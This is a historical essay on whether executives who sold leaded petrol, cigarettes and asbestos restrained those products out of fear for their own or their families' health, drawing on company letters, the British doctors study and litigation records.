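On 30 October Midgley met reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters in New York. According to Kovarik, he poured the fluid over his hands, dried them with a handkerchief and held a bottle under his nose for a minute. He said that brief exposure could not have caused what had happened to the workers, and blamed them for ignoring instructions. Less than two years earlier he had needed a winter to recover from exposure to the same substance. His demonstration shows that he was willing to take a small risk for the company, but it doesn't show that he thought the additive was harmless.

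### What the directors feared

Kettering later recalled that Standard Oil's directors were "in a blue funk" after the deaths and did not know what was going to happen to them. They probably feared for the company and their own positions rather than their health, since none of them worked at the Bayway plant. The state of New Jersey had closed the plant, and a county prosecutor took the deaths to a grand jury, which ended its inquiry in February 1925 without bringing charges.

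Letters between the companies' leaders support that reading. In June 1924, after the first deaths at Dayton and Deepwater, GM's president, Alfred Sloan, approved a medical committee to study the hazard. Irénée du Pont, the president of DuPont, wrote to him that the product might fail because of "its poisonous character" or because a better substitute appeared. When the committee issued a cautionary report that August, du Pont told Sloan that it did not disturb him. He argued that nitroglycerine was more dangerous to make and that car exhaust would produce only a fraction of the lead dust that came from worn paint.

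After the deaths at Bayway, a GM patent lawyer complained that Standard Oil had let them attract so much publicity, when GM had kept the deaths at Dayton quiet. Sloan replied in November that they had learned nothing new about the danger from the accident, so logically they should change nothing. But he said their position was now very different "psychologically", which made it more important to avoid another accident.

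So the leaders saw the poisoning of workers mainly as a threat to the business. In the letters that Kovarik quotes, none of them expresses fear for his own health or his family's. This is only moderate evidence that they felt no such fear, because the public archives lack the minutes of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up in August 1924 to sell the additive. But the leaders discussed the hazard frankly in the surviving letters, and a director who worried about his own children could have told Sloan without embarrassment.

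### Was the 1925 suspension voluntary?

New Jersey, New York City and Philadelphia banned leaded petrol after the Bayway deaths. Gulf Oil, a distributor, stopped selling it in November 1924 "in deference to public opinion". Sales continued in the Midwest until 5 May 1925, when the Ethyl company announced that it would suspend them everywhere during a federal inquiry. *The Ethyl Controversy* (Kovarik, 1993) links the announcement to a board meeting two weeks earlier.

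Howell, Chesley and colleagues, the seven experts whom the Surgeon General appointed to review the danger, wrote in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) that the company had "voluntarily discontinued" sales. But a GM lawyer told a court in the 1950s that so many cities had banned the product that the companies had to stop making and selling it.

Both accounts are partly right. The company gave up nothing in New York City, where it could not legally sell leaded petrol, but in Detroit it gave up sales that the authorities still allowed. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, had surveyed 170 people who handled the additive or the finished petrol and found no reason to stop its use.

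The company could also gain commercially from a pause. At Cumming's public conference on 20 May, New York State's health commissioner told him that most health officials would accept his opinion, according to the published proceedings. A favourable federal verdict might therefore reopen the markets the company had lost. The suspension was restraint, but it was not unaided, because it came six months after the first bans and had an obvious business purpose.

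At the conference Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the Ethyl company, promised that the company would stop distribution immediately if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. DuPont made a similar pledge about CFCs fifty years later. Such promises require critics to prove harm rather than companies to prove safety. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the companies could not abandon it merely out of fear. Earlier that day Alice Hamilton, Harvard's authority on industrial disease, had said that she knew of no trade using lead that had become entirely safe, even in well-run factories. Joseph Aub, a Harvard colleague, calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. By the early 1970s cars were emitting four times that amount.

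The seven experts had only a few months to examine drivers and garage workers in Ohio. They found some changes in the workers' blood cells but no outright lead poisoning. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the authorities regulated sales. They also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged the government to keep investigating, but it did not. Officials and scientists had come under pressure to play down the hazard, according to *'Gift of God'*, a history of the dispute. The Ethyl company resumed sales in 1926, and by the late 1930s nearly 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

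The decision to resume sales is better evidence about self-preservation than the suspension. GM's patents kept competitors from making tetraethyl lead, so the Ethyl partners could have spared their own families from leaded exhaust by keeping the product off the market, without needing anyone else's cooperation. The experts had just told them that slow poisoning remained possible, but the directors ignored this and acted on the experts' other finding, that there was no case for a ban.

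### Kehoe's theory of natural lead

The lead industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years, much as cigarette companies later paid scientists who cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Kehoe, who dominated the research, was the Ethyl company's medical director and ran a laboratory named after Kettering at the University of Cincinnati. He had also represented GM on the companies' Tetraethyl Lead Committee.

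Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that he found lead in the urine and stools of men with no known exposure to it at work. David Edsall of Harvard thought Kehoe had made a technical error or overlooked some exposure, because other researchers rarely found lead in ordinary people. Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural. He argued that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it was harmless below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

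The theory let executives believe that their families were safe. Howard later recalled that Midgley had pointed out from the start that everyone took in some lead from everyday sources such as city water. Howard said this had seemed to settle the matter for the men at Standard Oil. He had an interest in defending himself, but he may well have been telling the truth. People readily accept a theory that their product is harmless, and nobody outside the industry was doing enough research to challenge this one.

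Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to calculate the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites when he found by accident that lead from modern sources was contaminating his samples. It was in the air, the water and his hair. In 1965 he estimated that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If Patterson was right, Kehoe had mistaken widespread pollution for a natural level. Kehoe recommended publishing Patterson's paper so that other scientists could demolish it. Members of the institute's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry pressed Patterson's dean to dismiss him.

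### The children of the well-off

A national survey in 1976–1980 found that nearly 80 per cent of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and 99.8 per cent had more than 5. American health authorities now intervene at 3.5, and scientists estimate that the level before industrialisation was about 0.016.

Chen and colleagues do not break down the survey's results by family income, but the totals show that wealth could not have protected many children. Only two in every thousand had 5 micrograms or less. Even if all of them came from the richest 1 per cent of families, four-fifths of the children in those families would still have had more than 5. The totals don't show how many rich children had more than 10.

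An executive could lower his children's exposure to lead by buying a well-kept house in a quiet suburb, but he could not end it. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that the most severe poisoning occurred among children in run-down homes with peeling lead paint. But doctors also found raised lead levels in children who lived near busy city roads, including those in sound housing.

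His children would probably have seemed healthy. A child who loses a few points of intelligence has no rash or fever, and no parent can know how clever the child would otherwise have been. The loss shows only when many children are compared. Even a parent who suspected lead could blame paint, food or water pipes. One health official complained at the 1925 conference of people's "notorious indifference" to anything short of a disabling symptom. The delirium at Bayway led to bans within weeks, but the slower harm from exhaust continued for half a century.

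Kehoe's threshold made the harm even harder to see. A director who trusted it would have thought a daughter with 15 micrograms in her blood was well within the safe range. For most of the period, then, the directors were not knowingly poisoning their families. But they had serious warnings and chose not to find out more, although they could have paid for independent research. Exposure did not make them cautious, because they never felt in danger.

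### How leaded petrol ended

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new EPA the power to set limits on car exhaust. To meet them, carmakers chose the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead stops it from working. The EPA required filling stations to provide virtually lead-free petrol for new cars, mainly to protect the converters. GM no longer earned money from the lead additive, because it had sold its share of the Ethyl company in 1962.

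Older cars still burned leaded petrol, and the EPA wanted to limit the lead in it to protect public health. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, two of the agency's youngest employees, did much of the work on the rule. Industry witnesses said that it could endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery supposedly closed because of it. A lobbyist for a manufacturer of lead additives offered Hanson a better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the EPA's administrator that people needed lead for healthy growth. The agency issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group won a court order for a decision within 30 days.

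Bridbord and Hanson acknowledge that many public health scientists also resisted the rule, partly because they feared it would draw money and attention away from lead paint. The companies could therefore still cite respectable doubts in 1973. But they were fighting to preserve sales, and their executives' children breathed the same exhaust as the children the EPA wanted to protect.

The EPA's rule was meant to cut lead emissions from cars by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. A federal court upheld it in 1976, and the agency later tightened the limit to a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon from 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Between the 1976–1980 and 1999–2002 surveys, the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

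### Leaded aviation fuel

In 2026 many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol. Pilots and people who live near the airfields breathe some of the lead, but engine damage in flight is a more immediate danger to pilots. Some high-performance engines need high-octane fuel to prevent knock, which can cause such damage, so a pilot who thinks first of his own safety may prefer lead. In the early 1920s concern for engine safety led Midgley to the opposite choice. He privately advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific not to use his additive, because it still caused trouble with spark plugs and valves, and suggested a blend of petrol, benzene and alcohol instead.

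The EPA concluded in 2023 that lead from aircraft contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. But in 2024 Congress required airports that already sold leaded fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until a suitable unleaded replacement arrives. Alaska has a later deadline.

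## Cigarettes

Leaded exhaust reached a director's family whatever he did at home, but a director who sold cigarettes could avoid most of the harm by not smoking. He could therefore protect himself without restraining the product. In 1953 the American tobacco companies hired John Hill, the country's leading publicist, to answer the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Hill had given up cigarettes for his health about ten years earlier. Brandt (2007), in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, writes that such concerns about health did not affect Hill's work for his new clients.

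### Doctors who stopped smoking

In 1950 two large studies found that patients with lung cancer were much more likely to have smoked than other patients. Those studies started with people who were already ill, so the British medical researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill decided to ask doctors about their smoking first, then track which of them died and of what. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) explains that doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise, and that their death certificates were fairly reliable because they received good medical care.

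In October 1951 the two men sent out 59,600 questionnaires, according to CTSU, the Oxford unit that later ran the study. About two-thirds of Britain's male doctors, 34,439 men, gave usable answers, and only 17 per cent of them had never smoked. The researchers repeated the questions every few years and compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers of the same age.

By 1954 the researchers had confirmed the link with lung cancer. The full danger took decades to appear, because few of the older men had smoked cigarettes heavily since their youth. After 50 years, they found that men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes had died about ten years younger than men who never smoked. Men who stopped at 60 gained about three years of life, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten.

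The doctors changed their smoking habits long before those final results. In *Mortality in relation to smoking*, Doll and Peto (1976) compared the doctors' cigarette consumption with that of British men of the same ages.

| Year | Cigarettes a day, average for male doctors | As a share of the average for British men of the same ages |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 9.1 | 88% |
| 1956 | 7.7 | 68% |
| 1966 | 5.0 | 51% |
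| 1971 | 3.6 | 37% |

Some of this fall came from the deaths of heavy smokers. But the men who were still answering questions at the end had averaged 8.7 cigarettes a day in 1951, so most of the fall came from doctors who cut down or quit. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 1994) reported that among those who survived to 1990, the share who smoked cigarettes had fallen from 53 per cent to 7 per cent. The researchers warned that other doctors may not have changed as much, since the men in the study smoked less than those who had ignored the questionnaire, and knowing they were subjects of research into fatal disease may have influenced them. Doll gave up smoking because of his own findings.

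Doctors who quit smoking are the clearest case in the history of cigarettes of well-informed people acting on a danger to themselves. No law required them to stop, and doctors responded faster than the public did. But they had no power over cigarette production, and male doctors were well under 1 per cent of British men, so sales would barely have fallen even if all of them had quit.

Doctors' influence on the cigarette trade came later and was indirect. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for senior doctors, published a report on smoking. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the report, describes how the committee that wrote it decided in 1960 to address the public instead of the profession. The committee also left out air pollution, partly because people could avoid the dangers of smoking but not those of pollution. Ministers did little at first, but the doctors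 had begun to put outside pressure on the companies, which they had not done merely by quitting smoking themselves.

### The companies' answer

On 15 December 1953 the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* describes them as afraid that two new cancer studies could destroy their industry. In a memorandum, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could stop people from taking an interest in their health. The firm also interviewed the companies' research directors. One, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, thought it fortunate that cigarettes were "a habit they can't break". Another dreamed of being the first to sell a cancer-free cigarette.

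On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people. *TIRC Announced* reprints the text. The companies wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

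The committee did for cigarettes what Kehoe's laboratory had done for lead. It spent much of its money on questions that had little to do with smoking, and its first scientific chairman refused to sponsor animal experiments. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records that an American judge, Gladys Kessler, later called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

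Company leaders also promised to put safety before sales. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product harmed consumers. The encyclopedia entry *George Weissman* gives a longer but less well documented version, in which he spoke of harm to customers' health "and our own as well". If he said that, he was offering the executives' fear for their own health as a guarantee to the public.

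### What the companies knew

The companies' own scientists soon gave them reason to keep that promise. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco reported that all but one of the experts he met in North America believed that smoking caused the disease.

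Executives may have been less convinced. A tobacco lawyer recalled that in 1953 many of them expected scientists to clear cigarettes, and they could still point to respectable doubters. Philip Morris executives could less easily claim ignorance in the 1960s. *Ashes to Ashes*, Kluger's history of the industry, describes monthly seminars at which the company's research director, Helmut Wakeham, briefed senior managers, often on health. Joseph Cullman, the president, usually came and asked many questions. In November 1961 Wakeham told the company's research committee that his laboratory had found at least traces of 42 carcinogens (cancer-causing substances) in cigarette smoke. A few months later Cullman told shareholders that there was "no clinical proof" that smoking caused lung cancer.

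At that time no American law restricted cigarettes on health grounds, and no smoker had won damages, so Philip Morris's managers faced little legal pressure. They kept selling cigarettes despite a serious warning and a public promise to stop.

### Executives who smoked

Many of these people smoked their own product, but they had reasons to do so even if they doubted it was safe. Kluger writes that ambitious managers were wise to smoke, or at least pretend to, because colleagues might otherwise doubt their loyalty. Michael Miles, the first non-smoker to run Philip Morris, had come from its food business. He left after nearly three years, and two executives with long experience in tobacco took over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris CEO Quits; 2 Officers to Split His Duties*.

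Addiction was another reason. R.J. Reynolds Jr., the company founder's son, learned by 1960 that he had emphysema. He promised his wife that he would stop smoking, then bribed a servant to bring him cigarettes. He died in 1964. His son tells the story in *Death from Smoking in the R.J. Reynolds Family* (Reynolds, 1995), and says smoking also killed one of R.J. Jr.'s sisters and another of his sons. The younger Reynolds campaigns against tobacco, though he checked his brother's cause of death with a doctor. The family's deaths are weak evidence about corporate decisions, however, because R.J. Jr. sat on the board only briefly, in the 1940s.

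Alexander Spears is a better test, because he was both a chemist and the head of a cigarette company, Lorillard. He had smoked since he was 18, and a heart attack led him to quit in 1977. But he kept selling cigarettes, rose to chief executive and told Congress in 1994 that they were not addictive. He retired in 1999 and died of lung cancer at 68. The Los Angeles Times' *Alexander Spears III; Leader in Cigarette Industry* adds that his form of the cancer is most often associated with asbestos, so smoking may not have caused it.

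Hamish Maxwell, who ran Philip Morris from 1984 to 1991, did neither. He told an interviewer in the late 1980s that he had "no feelings of guilt, no trouble sleeping at night". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passings* (2014), he smoked until his late seventies and died at 87 with bladder cancer, which smoking makes more likely. History Oasis, a popular website, says tobacco chiefs chain-smoked while testifying under oath, but it names no hearing at which they did so.

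### Why no large company withdrew

Self-preservation gave a cigarette maker hardly any reason to stop selling cigarettes. In the earlier example of ten chemical companies, a director could cut his own risk by a tenth if he closed his factory. A cigarette maker who smoked could remove most of his risk by quitting, which cost his company nothing, and closing his factory would then have added almost nothing to his safety. His children might take up smoking, but he could try to dissuade them, and if he closed the factory they could still buy a rival's brand.

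His position gave him reasons to carry on. Smokers who could no longer buy Marlboro would have bought Camel, so a company that withdrew alone would have lost its business without saving many lives. If it said it was leaving because cigarettes kill, it would also have admitted that the ones it had already sold were deadly, giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. Lawsuits over deadly products later bankrupted asbestos companies.

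Philip Morris protected itself by buying other businesses. By 1963 products such as razor blades and chewing gum brought in nearly a fifth of its sales. Cullman denied that "the health thing" had anything to do with these purchases, but Kluger finds the denial hard to believe. In the 1980s Maxwell spent almost $19 billion on General Foods and Kraft. The company could now keep selling cigarettes and still survive if those sales collapsed.

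### The search for a safer cigarette

In a 1961 memorandum, Wakeham proposed a "medically acceptable" cigarette with less irritating smoke, controlled nicotine and fewer carcinogens. He thought the first two changes would take two to five years. He expected reducing the carcinogens to take seven to ten, because they occurred in almost every class of compound in the smoke, often in the same classes as the flavour.

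Philip Morris brought out two brands with elaborate filters, Paxton and Multifilter, in the early 1960s, but few smokers bought them. The company's lawyers, fearing lawsuits, made even this modest improvement harder to sell. If the company had advertised a cigarette as safer because it delivered less tar, it would have conceded that tar was dangerous, and therefore that ordinary cigarettes were too. When Cullman admitted to a magazine that health fears had created the market for filters, the company's general counsel was furious.

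The American government also hoped for a safer cigarette. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of a similar episode in dental research, notes that the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan one, assuming they wanted to sell it. Some people in the companies did. But Philip Morris meant the new cigarette to keep smokers buying, and it never withdrew its ordinary brands. Filters and milder smoke may have done harm, because smokers could inhale more deeply and believe they were safer.

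### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett, the smallest of the major American manufacturers, with about 2 per cent of the market, made the first major break from the industry's defence. In the mid-1990s state governments were suing the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. One bad verdict could have ruined Liggett, though a bigger rival could hope to survive one. Its owner, the financier Bennett LeBow, settled with several states in March 1996. A year later he settled with many more, acknowledged that smoking was addictive and caused lung cancer, and agreed to hand over internal documents. Other tobacco executives called him "Judas", according to History Oasis.

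LeBow was protecting his company from the courts, so his restraint depended on outside pressure. Liggett also did little to restrain its product. It accepted limits on marketing and put a warning about addiction on its packets, but it kept selling cigarettes. At the time, LeBow hoped to merge Liggett with R.J. Reynolds, and a settlement that covered both companies would have made the deal more attractive.

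### Heated tobacco and vapes

For most of the century, cigarette companies had no substitute that could earn them similar profits, but they now have several. Vapes heat a liquid that contains nicotine, and devices such as Philip Morris International's IQOS warm tobacco without burning it. Burning produces most of the carcinogens in smoke, so these products are probably less harmful than cigarettes, though not harmless.

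When Philip Morris International launched IQOS in Britain in 2016, its chief executive said the company could eventually stop selling cigarettes (Fortune, *Philip Morris CEO Sketches a Future Where the Company Doesn't Sell Cigarettes*, 2016). Ten years later, smoke-free products bring in just over 40 per cent of its revenue, and cigarettes and other smoked tobacco bring in the rest. Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing* attributes the growth in a record quarter in 2026 to cigarettes.

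Revenue can rise while people smoke less if the company raises prices. Philip Morris International shipped roughly a quarter fewer cigarettes in 2024 than in 2016. In Japan, where IQOS caught on early, cigarette sales fell much faster after it arrived, so the substitute probably caused a good part of the decline there. Elsewhere its effect is hard to separate from the effects of taxes and smoking bans. The company's motive is clearer, since its oldest market was shrinking under outside pressure and it had found something else to sell to the same customers, much as DuPont had with CFCs.

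### What reduced smoking

About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11 per cent did in 2023. Many quit because they feared for their health, as the British doctors had, but governments and courts also made smoking more expensive, less convenient and less visible. Taxes are among the measures with the best evidence. By the usual estimate, a 10 per cent rise in price cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4 per cent. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, and the United States followed in 1971.

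Litigation also worked partly by raising prices. In November 1998 the four largest American manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and raised cigarette prices to cover the cost. They also gave up billboards and cartoon characters in advertising. The states' lawyers forced them to close the research council that had grown out of the Frank Statement, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* recounts. Earlier in 1998 the chairman of Philip Morris had said he did not know whether anyone died from smoking. In October 1999 the company wrote on its website that there was a medical consensus that smoking caused lung cancer, but a few months later it denied that this was an admission.

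The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, commits more than 180 countries and other parties to measures such as health warnings and limits on advertising. About 1.2 billion people still used tobacco in 2024.

Some governments now want to phase out tobacco sales by permanently banning them to anyone born on or after a set date. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022 and repealed it before it took effect, and the Maldives began enforcing one in November 2025. Britain's became law in April 2026, as Partridge reported in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (2026). From 1 January 2027 British shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. Gibraltar's government has proposed a ban with the same cut-off date, as GBC reported in November in *Disposable vapes and nicotine pouches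 banned as part of Smoke-Free Generation Bill* (2026). Britain has restricted tobacco substitutes less severely. Since October 2026 shops there may not sell any vape or nicotine product to people under 18, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026).

The British cut-off date exempts everyone who can already buy cigarettes legally when the ban begins. The members of parliament who voted for the ban can therefore go on smoking, and tobacco companies keep their existing adult customers until those customers quit or die.

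## Asbestos

Asbestos shows how managers behaved when the harm fell almost entirely on other people. The dust was in mines, factories and shipyards, while company directors worked in offices. They didn't have to give up anything to protect themselves, unlike tobacco directors, who had to avoid smoking.

Asbestos is a group of minerals with fibres that resist fire and can be woven, sprayed or packed. Henry Ward Johns began selling products made from it in the late 1860s, and his business grew into Johns-Manville, the largest American producer. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (1988), Calhoun and Hiller's study of the company, explains that almost any work with the mineral releases tiny fibres. Up to half of the fibres a person inhales lodge in the lungs, where the body cannot easily remove them.

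The fibres cause three main diseases:

- Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs that leaves people short of breath. It usually develops over 10 to 30 years, and more dust makes it worse.
- Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 30 years after the first exposure, and smoking greatly increases the risk.
- Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It stays hidden for 20 to 40 years, then kills quickly, and almost nobody gets it without exposure to asbestos.

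James Fischer bagged and ground asbestos at a New Jersey factory between 1938 and 1945, with a break for farm work. According to the state supreme court's judgment in his case, *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (Clifford, 1986), nobody warned him of any danger, and his lung disease first appeared in 1977. An executive who was 50 when Fischer started would have been 89 when he fell ill.

About 11 million Americans breathed asbestos dust at work. Exposure was heaviest in shipyards during the Second World War, but miners, factory workers and the insulators who fitted asbestos to pipes and boilers also breathed a great deal of it. Some workers' wives and children fell ill from dust brought home on work clothes. In 2006 New Jersey's highest court held that property owners could be liable for such illness, an outcome the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2006) had opposed.

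One owner, Johns, probably did die of asbestos exposure. Doctors now believe the chronic lung condition that killed him in 1898 was asbestosis, according to the wiki SourceWatch. But doctors did not report the first case of the disease until 1906, so he could not have known what was killing him. His successors knew far more about the danger, but they were exposed to much less of the dust.

### What managers knew in the 1930s

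Johns-Manville later admitted in court that by the early 1930s it knew heavy exposure caused asbestosis. At one manufacturer, X-rays of the 1932 workforce revealed dust disease in 327 people, or 29 per cent, but nobody published the results at the time. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* reports that nearly two-thirds of them had also breathed other dusts, mostly coal, so asbestos was not the only possible cause. Even so, the company was advised to warn its workers and move the sick ones to less dusty areas.

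Former employees were already making claims against Johns-Manville, and in November 1933 a committee of its board authorised the president to settle them as he saw fit. The next month the company's managers met with managers from Raybestos-Manhattan, the second-largest producer, to discuss how the industry might reduce the risk to workers. According to the minutes, they also agreed to continue keeping the matter confidential for the time being.

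The best-known evidence is the correspondence of Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan. Simpson had asked the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, not to print anything about asbestosis. In 1935 she asked him whether she now could, and suggested a positive article on the industry's precautions. Simpson consulted Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's lawyer, who replied that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". If she did publish, Brown wanted her to use American data, because the disease was supposedly milder in America than in England. Brown was still writing to Simpson about her plans in 1941, when he said she would probably drop a review of a book on dust disease.

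Neither man had any reason to pretend in these letters, and the surviving extracts show worry about publicity and claims but no concern for their own health. In 1978 a judge named Price concluded that the industry had played down the danger in the 1930s "for fear of the promotion of lawsuits", according to a news report of the time that Common Dreams (2024) reproduces. The threat to their companies led the two men to hide the hazard instead of limiting it.

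Johns-Manville argued that doctors did not know enough to justify warnings until 1964. The cancer risk was indeed uncertain, and the doctors who examined the 1932 workforce apparently thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, the lung disease caused by stone dust. The New Jersey judges also accepted that Johns-Manville may have taken some steps to protect its own employees. But it apparently did nothing for people like Fischer, who worked for its customers. Uncertainty about cancer did not justify keeping quiet about asbestosis, which the company already knew about.

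### Research under contract

Companies also controlled much of the research. Johns-Manville had begun paying for animal experiments in the late 1920s, and in 1936 Brown and Simpson proposed a joint programme for the industry at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Simpson thought it would be good to share the findings with doctors, provided the findings were "of the right type". The contract let the companies decide whether, how far and in what form to release the results, and it required the laboratory to submit each manuscript for their approval.

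The manufacturers used that power. In October 1948 an executive at Keasbey & Mattison, another manufacturer, thanked Brown for a copy of the laboratory's new report on asbestos and for his comments on it. In the same letter, he accepted an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom that November (*Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments*, 1948). Some of the published studies were misleading. In the 1950s industry-funded papers emphasised that asbestosis did not cause cancer, which did not rule out that asbestos itself did. Lilienfeld (1991) concludes in *The silence* that the industry systematically gathered evidence that asbestos caused cancer and then suppressed it.

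Managers also kept individual diagnoses from workers. Kenneth Smith, a doctor who joined Johns-Manville in 1944, regularly saw employees with asbestosis and often recommended moving them away from the dust. But Calhoun and Hiller found that the company did not tell affected workers their examination results, and that one plant's outside doctor reportedly did not learn until 1972 that the plant used asbestos. A worker who did not know he was ill had no reason to leave a dusty job, give up cigarettes or claim compensation.

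Baron & Budd, a law firm that represents asbestos victims, quotes testimony from Charles Roemer, who had worked for a smaller company, Unarco. Roemer testified that at a meeting in the early 1940s, either Vandiver Brown or his brother Lewis, Johns-Manville's president, called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees they had asbestosis. Roemer said he asked whether Brown would let such men work until they dropped dead, and Brown answered, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." This is one man's memory, but it fits Johns-Manville's practice of not telling sick workers about their disease.

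### The insurers who refused

Life insurers had become cautious long before this. *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)*, a June 1918 government bulletin (Hoffman, 1918), recorded that American and Canadian companies generally declined to insure asbestos workers. The medical evidence was thin. That year an American journal described X-ray changes in 15 people who had worked with asbestos, and the disease did not yet have a name. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* attributes the refusals to the cost of insuring people so likely to fall ill.

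An insurer can lose money when asbestosis kills a policyholder early. Suppose a worker pays $20 a year for a policy that gives his widow $500. If he lives another 40 years, the insurer collects $800 and makes $300, ignoring interest. If asbestosis kills him after 15 years, the insurer collects only $300 and loses $200. The manufacturer that employed him has to replace an experienced man, which costs it very little unless the family sues and wins.

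Insurers also had better information than most employers. Dublin (1917) explained in *Causes of Death, by Occupation* that insurers paid so many claims that they had full records of what people in each trade died of, and that they studied these records partly in their own interest. They could turn away asbestos workers without first proving that the dust was deadly, and they lost little business by doing so because these workers were a tiny part of the market.

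The insurers' refusals to sell policies were a form of positional self-preservation. They protected the insurers' own money but left workers' families without cover. The insurers had no power over asbestos production beyond refusing policies, and this did not force any factory to clean its air. Johns-Manville's annual sales grew to about $40 million by 1925, and by 1934 it was making 1,400 products, most of them with asbestos.

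Lilienfeld found that many insurers worked with the manufacturers to suppress evidence that asbestos causes cancer. An insurer can turn down a new customer, but once it has agreed to cover a company's claims, it saves money when sick workers don't make any. That may explain why some insurers stayed silent about a hazard that others had refused to cover.

### Selikoff and the lawsuits

In the early 1960s Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, studied insulation workers. Because he was independent of the manufacturers, they could not stop him from publishing. His group examined 307 deaths, of which 53 were from lung cancer and 34 from cancer of the stomach or colon. He presented his findings at a conference of the New York Academy of Sciences in 1964, which *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* calls a turning point. Johns-Manville began putting health warnings on its asbestos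 products that year. Selikoff and the unions then lobbied for federal limits on dust, which took effect in 1972.

The lawsuits did more damage to Johns-Manville. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a claim by Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, ruling that manufacturers could be liable if they failed to test for foreseeable dangers or warn users about them. Plaintiffs brought 159 new suits against Johns-Manville in 1976. That year its insurers refused to renew its policies because they could not estimate what future claims would cost, so the company had to pay its own legal bills from then on. In 1977 a lawyer discovered Simpson's letters, which made it much harder for the company to plead ignorance. Plaintiffs brought 792 new suits in 1978.

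In August 1982 the company filed for bankruptcy, although it had held $2.3 billion in assets the previous December. The filing froze every claim. Under the plan the court approved in 1986, a trust for victims would pay out an expected $2.5–3 billion and eventually own most of the company, while existing shareholders lost nearly all their stake. Calhoun and Hiller argue that this was fairer than it looked, because closing the company would have left nothing for people who had not yet fallen ill.

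Litigation was a wasteful way to help victims. By the time of the bankruptcy, the industry and its insurers had spent $606 million defending asbestos cases, and plaintiffs had spent $164 million bringing them. Victims had received $236 million after costs, less than a quarter of the total.

### American rules and the 2024 ban

American asbestos use peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973, the year of the Borel decision, and had fallen to about 50 tons by 2025. *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), the US Geological Survey's annual summary, attributes the decline to health and liability concerns, which led manufacturers to switch to materials such as glass, cellulose and synthetic fibres.

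A national ban contributed little to this, because there wasn't one for most of the period. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but two years later the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out most of the rule. The judges held that the agency had not shown a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk, as the law then required. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. Many other rich countries acted sooner. Germany banned asbestos in 1993, and the European Union required all its members to do so by 2005.

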